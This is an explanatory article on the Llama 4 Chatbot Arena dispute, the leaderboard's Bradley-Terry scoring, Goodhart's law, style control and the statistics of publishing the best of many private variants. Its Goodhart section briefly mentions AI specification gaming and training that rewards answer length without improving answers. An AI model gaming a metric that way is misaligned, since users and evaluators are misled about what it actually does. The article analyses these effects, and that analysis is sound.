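# Llama 4, "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Goodhart's law on Chatbot Arena

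## How Chatbot Arena scores models, and what Goodhart's law says

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for AI chatbots. Visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, but the score belonged to a chat-tuned version that Meta had not released. Weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, reported that a few companies could test many unreleased versions on the leaderboard and publish only the best score. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard and has since renamed itself Arena, disputed much of the paper.

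### From a vote to a score

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt. The site sends it to two models and shows the answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the two answers, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. A comparison that ends in a vote is called a battle.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask voters only which answer is better because they saw little hope of getting so many strangers to follow one marking scheme. They also discard conversations that mention a model or company by name, since a voter who knows which model is which may vote for the brand.

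Ranking models by their share of wins would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for strength and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two such numbers. If s_i and s_j are the scores of models i and j, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400))

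The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' scores. Voters should prefer the leader in about 51% of battles if it is 10 points ahead, 55% if it is 38 points ahead, and 64% if it is 100 points ahead. The 400 in the formula is a convention from chess ratings. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a two-part tutorial, reproduces the Arena code that uses it. Chiang and colleagues write the same relationship with powers of e, and multiplying their coefficients by about 174 converts them to points.

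A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With two models, the gap in scores follows directly from the win rate, so 64 wins in 100 battles imply a gap of about 100 points. With more models, the scores must account for every pairing at once. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula puts A about 200 points above C and predicts that A will win 76% of their battles. If A's actual win rate against C is lower, no set of scores can match all three win rates exactly, so the computer chooses a compromise that makes the votes as a whole most probable.

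In its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, ranked models by Elo ratings. Elo, a system used in chess, adjusts both players' ratings after every game, so the ratings depend on the order of the games. The second part of *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* reports that replaying the same battles in reverse order changed the ratings substantially. In December 2023 LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once, and reported much more stable ratings. The resulting rating, still on an Elo-like scale, is the Arena score.

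Because the votes are only a sample, each score comes with a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true score, say, 95% of the time. Chiang and colleagues had an average of about 8,000 votes per model in January 2024. By a rough calculation that treats the opponents' scores as known, 8,000 evenly matched battles give a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, and 1,000 battles give one of more than 20 points either way. A 10-point lead based on few votes may therefore be luck.

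The ranking rule in the 2024 paper accounts for uncertainty in the scores. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own, so close competitors can share a place. The rule guards against ranking a model too low, but not against ranking it too high. Chiang and colleagues note that a reversed version would guard against the latter.

### What the fit takes for granted

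The confidence intervals account for random variation in the votes sampled, but not for violations of the model's assumptions, several of which matter to the 2025 dispute.

The scoring method assumes unbiased sampling. In the 2024 design, the site favours pairs of models where another vote would reduce uncertainty most, and the fit compensates by giving extra weight to votes on pairs that were unlikely to come up. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the mix of opponents would hardly matter, since the same score gaps would explain the results from any mix. Because it is only approximately right, a model's score depends somewhat on which opponents it faced. Unbiased sampling also requires that nobody choose which results to keep after seeing them. If a developer tests ten versions and publishes only the best one's score, the interval around that score doesn't account for the other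 nine.

Giving each competitor a single strength also makes sense only if the competitor, the voters and the questions stay roughly the same. Chiang and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Meta's Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations, which correspond to gaps of nearly 590 points and about 23 points on the Arena's scale. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, but with differences this large, a change in what visitors ask could move the scores even if the models stayed the same.

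Voters seem to be steadier, at least in which model they prefer, which is what counts for a ranking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters grew harder to please, with the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rising by 1.71 percentage points a month. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The data end eight months before the Llama 4 dispute, so they don't show whether this was still true then.

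Finally, the comparisons have to be connected. Suppose the models fall into two groups, and no model in one ever meets a model in the other. Adding 50 points to every score in the first group would not change the predictions for any battle that took place, so the votes cannot show how the groups compare. If only a few battles link the groups, the comparison between them depends entirely on those battles. Singh and colleagues argue that the way the Arena retires models can violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and make the rankings less reliable.

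Even a perfect fit recovers only what voters prefer, which is not quite the same as quality. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of battles again, blind, checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. In battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b, the voters gave GPT-4-Turbo an 81% win rate, while two students gave it 89% and 87%. Those win rates imply a gap of roughly 250 rating points for the voters and 330 to 370 for the students, so the voters ranked the models correctly but understated the stronger one's advantage. Chiang and colleagues also expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and acknowledged that the votes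 measure helpfulness but not safety.

### Why the board came to matter

Vicuna-13B, an open chat assistant, led the first leaderboard, which covered one week in the spring of 2023. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. In conference slides from later that year, Chiang and colleagues reported more than 1.5 million votes on over 100 models and listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the labs that had adopted the platform. Singh and colleagues judged that by early 2025 Chatbot Arena was the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models. A high rank meant that outsiders had favoured a lab's model without knowing whose it was, which the lab could not show with its own test results.

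The press covered the leaderboard itself as news. Singh and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal article about the Berkeley project that had become the AI industry's obsession, and a February 2025 Bloomberg piece on how the site had signaled the arrival of the Chinese company DeepSeek before the rest of the world noticed. The evidence that investors followed the leaderboard is more indirect. The venture capital firm a16z helped sponsor the 2024 paper, and Singh and colleagues argue that benchmarks in general influence funding decisions.

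Part of the Arena's appeal was that it differed from most tests of language models, which use a fixed list of questions with known answers. Such tests are cheap to run and repeatable, but their questions circulate on the internet, and once they get into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization. These tests also suit tasks with one right answer better than the open-ended requests that people actually make. Visitors to the Arena wrote new prompts every day, so it had no fixed list of questions that could leak, and it had no answer key for models to learn.

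Crude vote-stuffing also looked manageable, though the evidence was slight. Chiang and colleagues tested a statistical check for suspicious voters on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the suspicious users and one of the ordinary ones. These defences address memorised answers and junk votes, but they don't stop a developer from studying what voters like or choosing which results the public sees.

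### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart developed his law from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had most closely tracked national income, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and national income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

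Most people know the law in a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is catchier but more sweeping than Goodhart's. He described a tendency in a relationship between two quantities, and a relationship can weaken without vanishing. His more cautious wording is more useful for a leaderboard. A higher Arena score may be a good sign of a better model when nobody has built the models with the Arena in mind. The open question is how much of that relationship remains once developers work to raise the score.

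*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can fail to track the goal it stands in for. In all four, nobody can observe the goal directly.

In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky errors. The student who comes top in an exam is probably able and probably also lucky. If luck varies as much as ability and both follow a bell curve, a student who scores 20 points above average can be expected to be about 10 points above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable whenever a metric is inexact.

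**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when the relationship between a measure and the goal holds over the ordinary range in which people observed it, but fails at the extremes. A longer queue usually points to a better restaurant, but the longest queue in town may be outside a restaurant that is giving food away.

**Causal** Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, holding a match to a thermometer raises the reading but does not warm the room. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to chatbots. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run longer. Training that rewards length will then produce longer answers that are no better.

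In the **adversarial** form of Goodhart's law, other people respond to the metric in pursuit of their own goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The four kinds often occur together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, argues that the regressional kind does not belong on the list. The objection has some force, because when errors follow a bell curve, the top scorer is still the best bet, though not as good as its score. But this depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation, metric equals goal plus error, and lets very large errors be more common than very large values of the goal. Among the top scores, the correlation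 between metric and goal then turns negative, so a higher score suggests a lower value of the goal.

People often confuse specification gaming with Goodhart's law, a related idea. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes specification gaming in AI systems as satisfying the letter of an instruction while missing its intent. A child who is told to clear the toys off the floor and pushes them under the bed has gamed the specification. Specification gaming is a behavior, whereas Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a statistical relationship, and either can occur without the other. A lab that honestly picks its highest-scoring model and then overrates it has run into the regressional effect without gaming anything. The child exploited a badly worded instruction, and no statistical relationship had to break down for that to happen.

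## Tuning a model to please voters: the Llama 4 entry

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download and run. In the launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta claimed that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost in its class, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

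The version that scored 1417 differed from the one Meta had released for download. Meta described the Arena version in fine print as "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch first reported this detail, and The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) brought it to a wider audience. People who had tried both versions already suspected that the two differed. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Llama 4*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that many users found the model's behaviour on the Arena drastically different from its behaviour elsewhere, even when they followed Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users missed the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in Arena battles.

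LMArena responded on 8 April by releasing more than 2,000 of the entry's battles for public review and promising to add the downloadable version to the Arena. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2025), it wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customised for human preference. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the entry's answers in the released battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. A reviewer for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters preferred answers that were wordy and often wrong. The reviewer gave no count, but this impression fits the earlier finding that Arena voters sometimes miss factual errors.

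By 11 April the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) listed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of them already months old.

How often voters would prefer the chat version to the downloadable model depends on the gap in points, which can't be calculated from a fall of thirty places. If the downloadable model were 150 points below the chat version's 1417, for example, voters should prefer the chat version in about 70% of battles. The Decoder cautions that score differences on the board are often marginal, so a fall of thirty places can reflect a small gap in points. However, the ranking rule in the 2024 Arena paper puts a model 32nd only if 31 others are clearly ahead of it. If that rule still applied, chance in the votes is unlikely to explain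 the drop.

### Three complaints and one thought experiment

Critics of the entry made three complaints, often together: Meta had tested one model and released another, it had tuned the tested model to voters' taste, and voters' taste is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

If Meta had released the chat version as Maverick on 5 April, the first complaint would not have applied. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

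The second complaint would still hold, but it would be weaker. Chatbot developers are supposed to care what people like, and someone who wanted a pleasant assistant would have got roughly what they expected from the votes. The ranking would still have misled readers who took second place as a sign of general ability. Insofar as length and emojis win votes without making answers better, tuning for them is causal Goodhart, whether or not the developer releases the tuned model.

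The third complaint would still stand, since it applies to every model on the board. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Votes also reveal little about how well a model handles long texts, since few visitors to a chat site paste in a novel before voting. In a test of long stories by the fiction site Fiction.live, reported by The Decoder, Llama 4 Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly at a length of 120,000 tokens (very roughly 90,000 words), against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

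The 32nd-place ranking was no more accurate a measure of ability than the second-place one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the downloadable Maverick 49 points on an index of seven standard tests, one point behind GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its Arena rank was low partly because voters were comparing it with models that other labs had probably tuned for conversation too.

Of the three, the substitution was the most clearly wrong and the easiest for Meta to avoid. It also made the tuning worse for users, because they did not even get the conversational style that had won the votes.

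### Taking style out of the score

LMArena already had a partial answer to the second complaint. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe "style control", which estimates how much the look of an answer affects votes and removes that effect from the scores. They add style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

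Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. The γ terms, which are the same for every model, measure how much each difference sways voters.

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token difference gives a z of about 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The computer fits the strengths and the style effects together. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length term accounts for that advantage, and a model that won because its answers were longer gets a lower strength.

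Li and colleagues found that length mattered more than formatting. With style control on, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

Under style control, the experimental Llama 4 entry fell from second to fifth, with a score of 1307, according to The Decoder. Its earlier score of 1417 came from a separate fit, and adding style terms can shift every model's score, so the 110-point difference does not measure the effect of style. The drop of three places is a safer comparison, and it is smaller than one might expect given how the answers looked.

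That could mean that the chat version gave better answers than most of its rivals. But the 2024 method left out two of the features that users noticed most, emojis and an upbeat tone, so fifth place still included any votes the entry had won with them. LMArena later added both to style control in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which counts emojis and rates sentiment on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

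Style control can also overcorrect. Li and colleagues point out that working through a reasoning problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better. A regression on past votes cannot fully separate the two effects, so it may attribute some of the effect of good reasoning to length. They proposed randomised trials to measure how much length and formatting matter on their own.

### Meta's defence

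A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that the entry was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". The first statement is true, as Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants on the Arena in the run-up to the launch. Gabriel added that Meta had released its open version and looked forward to seeing how developers would customise it.

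Meta could also point out that it had not hidden that the entry was experimental. The launch post called it an experimental chat version, and the leaderboard listed it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* accepts that the label was correct, but objects that there was no accompanying note that the results were not from the freely available model. This objection seems right, because a careful reader could learn that the entry was experimental but would have had to guess that the downloadable model behaved differently.

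A separate rumour held that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in benchmark tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality that users reported on outside services that had not yet set the models up properly. Technical problems do occur in launch weeks. Artificial Analysis, for example, raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 after it began to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A", though that fault was in the marking rather than the installation of the model. Neither of Al-Dahle's points bears on the Arena score of 1417, because the Arena has no fixed test set to train on (whether labs train on its visitors' prompts is a separate matter) and Meta had acknowledged that the version on the leaderboard was different from the released model.

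### The rule before and after

The Verge and heise online both reported that entering a customised model was not explicitly forbidden. That is right about testing, because the policy that LMSYS (2024) had last updated in May 2024 let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and see the results in private. But it limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use through open weights, a programming interface (API) or a public service. Meta had not released the chat version it entered, so that version did not meet this requirement. LMArena listed it anyway and so shares some of the responsibility. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena later insisted that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the listing.

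The mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* tightened the wording, so that listed models had to be "generally available to the public". LMArena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, go further. A developer that wants a score on the board before release must:

- commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks of the score;
- confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release;
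- keep the model accessible for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs from the one tested, LMArena removes the entry until it can test the public version. It also marks any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

These rules cover the substitution but not the tuning. A lab may still train a model to suit voters' taste if it releases that model. It could even comply by offering a chat-tuned version through an API and a plainer one for download, then advertising the first version's score in a launch post about both. The version of the policy dated 30 April 2026 also let a developer choose the system prompt for its listed model, an easy way to change a model's manner without retraining it. The current text does not include that permission.

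### LeCun's account

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This charge is broader than the one from April 2025, which concerned one version on one leaderboard. If LeCun is right, no single model produced all the results that Meta published.

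LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but he did not lead the team. He had said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was also leaving to found a company based on a rival approach, and he openly criticized the people now in charge. His remark is good evidence of what senior people at Meta believed, but weaker evidence of which model Meta used for each test.

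Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores in particular areas, but he does not say which statement he means. Gabriel's acknowledgement covered only the chat version.

LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. If his account is accurate, the score hurt the team far more than it helped.

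### When tuning pays

Meta had a choice between making Maverick better and making it more popular with voters. Two 2026 papers use game theory to study when a leaderboard pushes developers towards the second. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) assume each developer has a model of fixed underlying ability and can raise its score by spending effort on tuning that helps only on the benchmark. This effort costs money, and each place on the leaderboard brings a reward, such as publicity or customers.

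Everything turns on the cost of overtaking the model one place above. Let e_r be the least tuning that would lift the model in place r past its neighbour, c(e_r) the cost of that tuning, and R_r the reward for place r. Tuning pays if

c(e_r) < R_(r−1) − R_r

that is, if overtaking costs less than the higher place is worth. Suppose third place is worth 10 and second place 20. A developer in third that can overtake for 4 will do so, which gives the developer it passed a reason to respond. If overtaking costs 12, it stays put.

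Chen and colleagues prove that if the inequality holds anywhere on the board, the game has no stable outcome in pure strategies (where developers don't choose at random), because some developer always has a reason to change how much it tunes. If it holds nowhere, the only stable outcome is that nobody tunes and the ranking follows ability. The argument for the second result starts with the developer in last place, which stops tuning because it gains nothing unless it overtakes someone. The developer above it then has nobody to fend off, so it stops too, and so on up the board. The proofs assume, among other things, that closing the gap never gets easier for a weaker model as the target score rises.

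Chen and colleagues measured how much extra training a model needs to overtake another on a benchmark. They trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and used size as a stand-in for ability. Only 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples, were enough to change the ranking. They also considered a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the organiser gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before testing it. After 3,000 such steps the easy gains were gone, and a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to move up a place. That last figure comes from curves fitted to the training results, so its exact size is unreliable, but the remedy clearly makes overtaking harder.

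The remedy would be awkward for LMArena, which would have to train every entry on voters' preferences but does not have the weights of closed models such as Gemini. Style control has a similar aim. It reduces the advantage a model gets from length and formatting, so a developer must find some other way to overtake rivals. A friendlier chatbot may also be a better product for some users, so the Arena cannot separate useful tuning from useless tuning as cleanly as the theory does, which treats all benchmark-specific tuning as worthless to users.

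Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume instead that investment produces real capabilities and that developers want to win a larger share of comparisons, whatever their rank. Under these assumptions, a slightly better model wins slightly more often, with no jump in reward for overtaking the model ranked above it, and a stable outcome exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough. Which theory fits better depends on what a lab gets from the leaderboard. A lab that wants a launch-day headline about second place is closer to the first theory.

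Their data suggest that the temptation to tune a model to overtake its rivals has grown. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the Arena's top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. When models are closer together, passing the next one takes less tuning. By Chen and colleagues' inequality, tuning is therefore worthwhile more often, unless the rewards for each place also shrink.

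There is also a more hopeful pattern in the same data. Across 106 releases by 12 developers, new models improved most in the categories where the developer had lagged. When the gap to the best rival was 10 points larger, the improvement was about 4.8 points larger. This looks like labs working on their weaknesses, but Raman and colleagues measure improvement by the Arena's own category ratings, which can't distinguish a lab that learned to write better code from one that learned what voters like in coding answers. They also don't claim that the leaderboard caused the catching up.

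## Publishing the best of many private tests

A developer can also raise its Arena score without tuning a model. It enters several variants under code names, waits for the votes, and publishes only the highest score. This selective disclosure is a central subject of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh and colleagues released at the end of April 2025 and later presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

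Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose language models compete with those of Meta, Google and OpenAI. The other five came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab with its own models on the leaderboard. The study grew out of a complaint in November 2024, when the Cohere researchers asked the Arena's organisers why their open-weight model Aya Expanse appeared in so few battles. During that exchange they learned that some companies were privately testing several variants at once. They disclose this history in the paper. Cohere's stake is a good reason to check the paper's claims closely, but it doesn't affect whether the arithmetic is right.

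### Finding the hidden variants

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. These data did not include private tests, because LMArena removes them before release. So from January to March 2025 the researchers ran a script that started about 150 battles a day on the site, 5,864 in all. The script asked both models "Who are you?", then asked a follow-up question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes should not have affected the scores.

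The researchers attributed an unlisted model to a company when its responses consistently named that company as its maker. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. On a separate leaderboard for questions about images they found 16 more from Meta, which brought its total to 43. They could not attribute another 14 variants to anyone.

Asking a model who made it is an unreliable way to identify it. LMArena's experimental routers, which pass a visitor's prompt on to another model, answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to correct for this by hand. Seven of Meta's 27 variants identified themselves four times or fewer. Without those seven, Meta would still have twice as many variants as Google, and LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply. The three months included the run-up to the Llama 4 launch, so Meta's usual number may be lower.

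The data don't include the private variants' scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the Llama 4 entry Meta published scored highest of the 27, although later papers sometimes state this as fact. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta and write only that one provider tested 27 variants before making one model public, which ranked second.

LMArena's published rules had allowed private testing since March 2024, and its *Celebrating Community Impact* advertised more than 300 pre-release tests. But it was only in its reply that LMArena promised to state explicitly that a developer could test several variants of a model.

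### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a developer enters N variants that voters like equally well. Their measured scores will still differ, because each rests on a limited number of votes. If F(x) is the chance that one variant scores below x, the chance that all N score below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller. The highest score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed any given value, and its average is higher by

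E[highest] − E[single] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

Singh and colleagues prove that this difference is positive whenever N is at least 2 and the scores vary. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which picking the top result also selects for good luck.

The excess depends on the number of votes. For evenly matched battles without ties, a score based on n votes has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard errors above the curve's center. If a developer tests 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, the best score will therefore be about 14 points too high on average.

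Visitors keep voting after the model's release, and the new votes do not share the luck of the old ones. If LMArena pools the winner's 3,000 private votes with 2,000 fresh ones, three fifths of the excess remains, or about 8.6 points. If it counts only the fresh votes, there is no excess on average. The same calculation for smaller numbers of variants gives:

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess at 3,000 votes each | After pooling with 2,000 fresh votes |
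|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 27 | 12.7 points | 7.6 points |
| 50 | 14.3 points | 8.6 points |

LMArena ran its own simulation from real Arena data and reported an excess of about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Ties may explain part of the gap between 11 and 14, since a tie moves a score less than a win or a loss. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for the same case, using an approximation that overestimates the excess. The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck alone therefore differ by only a few points.

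LMArena calls such boosts minimal. Their effect on win rates is small, since a model 11 points ahead should win about 52% of battles, but their effect on rank is larger. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on the Arena was winning 58% of its battles against the model in 20th place. That is a gap of about 56 points, or roughly 3 points per place, so 11 points could move a model up three or four places. The paper also notes that by then LMArena no longer let models share a rank.

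Pooling new votes with the original 3,000 removes the excess slowly. The winner would need about 18,000 new votes to cut the excess from 14 points to 2. LMArena is right that the bias fades to zero, but most of it remains when the launch-day headline appears.

### Where the larger figures come from

LMArena objected most strongly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points or more. In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary of their findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. Testing more variants cannot lower the expected maximum, so the two figures cannot come from the same simulation.

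The 100-point figure is probably left over from the first version. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects to a 100-point gain and to a simulation that drew scores directly from a bell curve. The revised simulation generates battles and fits Bradley-Terry scores to them. Singh, Nan and colleagues give neither figure in their NeurIPS slides.

Both figures assume that the variants really differ in how much voters like them. LMArena objected, correctly, that the researchers had chosen the size of these differences arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. By the bell-curve calculation, a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. A 100-point gain from 10 variants requires about 65, more than the gap Hays and colleagues found between first and 20th place. It is hard to believe that versions of one model usually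 differ that much.

When the variants differ in quality, most of the gain can be real. Suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes as before. The highest measured score will be about 47 points above the average variant's true score. (Singh and colleagues give about 56 for this case, again by approximation.) About 43 of those points are real, meaning voters do prefer the chosen variant by that much, and only about 4 are luck. Luck adds less here than it does with equal variants because the variant with the highest measured score is now usually one of the better ones.

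"The Leaderboard Illusion" calls the whole gain bias and says that it remains however many votes come in. This is misleading as a statement about the statistics. The 4 points of luck are an error in the winner's score that fresh votes will correct, but the 43 points are an accurate measurement of the winner. They would mislead only someone who took them to describe the developer's typical variant, or a different model that the developer released in the winner's place.

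### Two tests on the live site

The researchers also tried private testing themselves, with Cohere models that accept images. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One copy scored 1069 (with an interval extending 19 points one way and 23 the other) and the second scored 1052 (21 points one way and 22 the other). Four other models placed between them.

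LMArena replied that the scores were not substantially different because their intervals overlapped. If these are 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. Overlap is expected because the copies were identical, but chance alone still left four rivals ranked between them. The test therefore shows that chance can change the leaderboard's order, but not how often it does.

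Cohere's gain was also smaller than the gap between the two scores. If it had entered only one copy, it would have been equally likely to get either score, so choosing the higher one gained it 8 or 9 points over the average of the two.

For the second test, the researchers entered two checkpoints (versions saved during development) of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had reached the final round of Cohere's own selection, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. One scored 1097 (margins of error of 29 and 25 points) and the other 1059 (18 and 23), and nine other models ranked between them. If voters liked the two equally, a 38-point gap would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so some of it is probably real. But Singh and colleagues describe the scores as the "extreme ends" of those the two models obtained. If they picked the moment when the gap was widest, the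 evidence is weaker than the 3% suggests. One pair of checkpoints also can't show how much variants usually differ.

### Is finding the best variant a benchmark's job?

LMArena defends the part of the score gain that comes from real differences between the tested models. "A good benchmark should help people find the best model," LMArena wrote, adding that early feedback benefits both developers and users. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena said it is "a positive thing" if private testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

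There is a good case for using private tests to choose which model to release. Developers routinely finish training with several candidates and have to choose one. Blind votes from thousands of strangers are arguably better evidence than the opinions of the developer's own staff. If the developer releases the winner, users get a model that voters liked more than the other candidates.

Singh and colleagues reply that a clear lead on the Arena can persuade a developer to choose the variant that suits the Arena. Developers usually have to compromise between many tests when choosing a final model, and two candidates of similar overall ability may have different strengths. Singh and colleagues' second live test may be an example. Cohere's own tests had not clearly shown which of the two checkpoints was better, but Arena voters apparently had a clear preference. If they preferred one for its length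 or tone, picking it had much the same effect as tuning for those qualities. New votes won't correct this, because the new voters are likely to share the earlier voters' taste.

LMArena also went too far in claiming that any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements". Choosing among 27 finished variants doesn't improve any of them, and LMArena itself estimates that luck alone can add 11 points.

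The practice also distorts comparisons when some developers use it more than others. Singh and colleagues simulated two developers, one with slightly weaker models on average. The weaker developer ranked higher after testing several variants and publishing the best, while the stronger one entered a single model. Voters did prefer the higher-ranked model, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that its developer generally built better ones. If every developer tested the same number of variants, much of this advantage would cancel out. Whether they all had the chance to do so is a separate dispute about access to the site.

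### What publishing every score would leave unsolved

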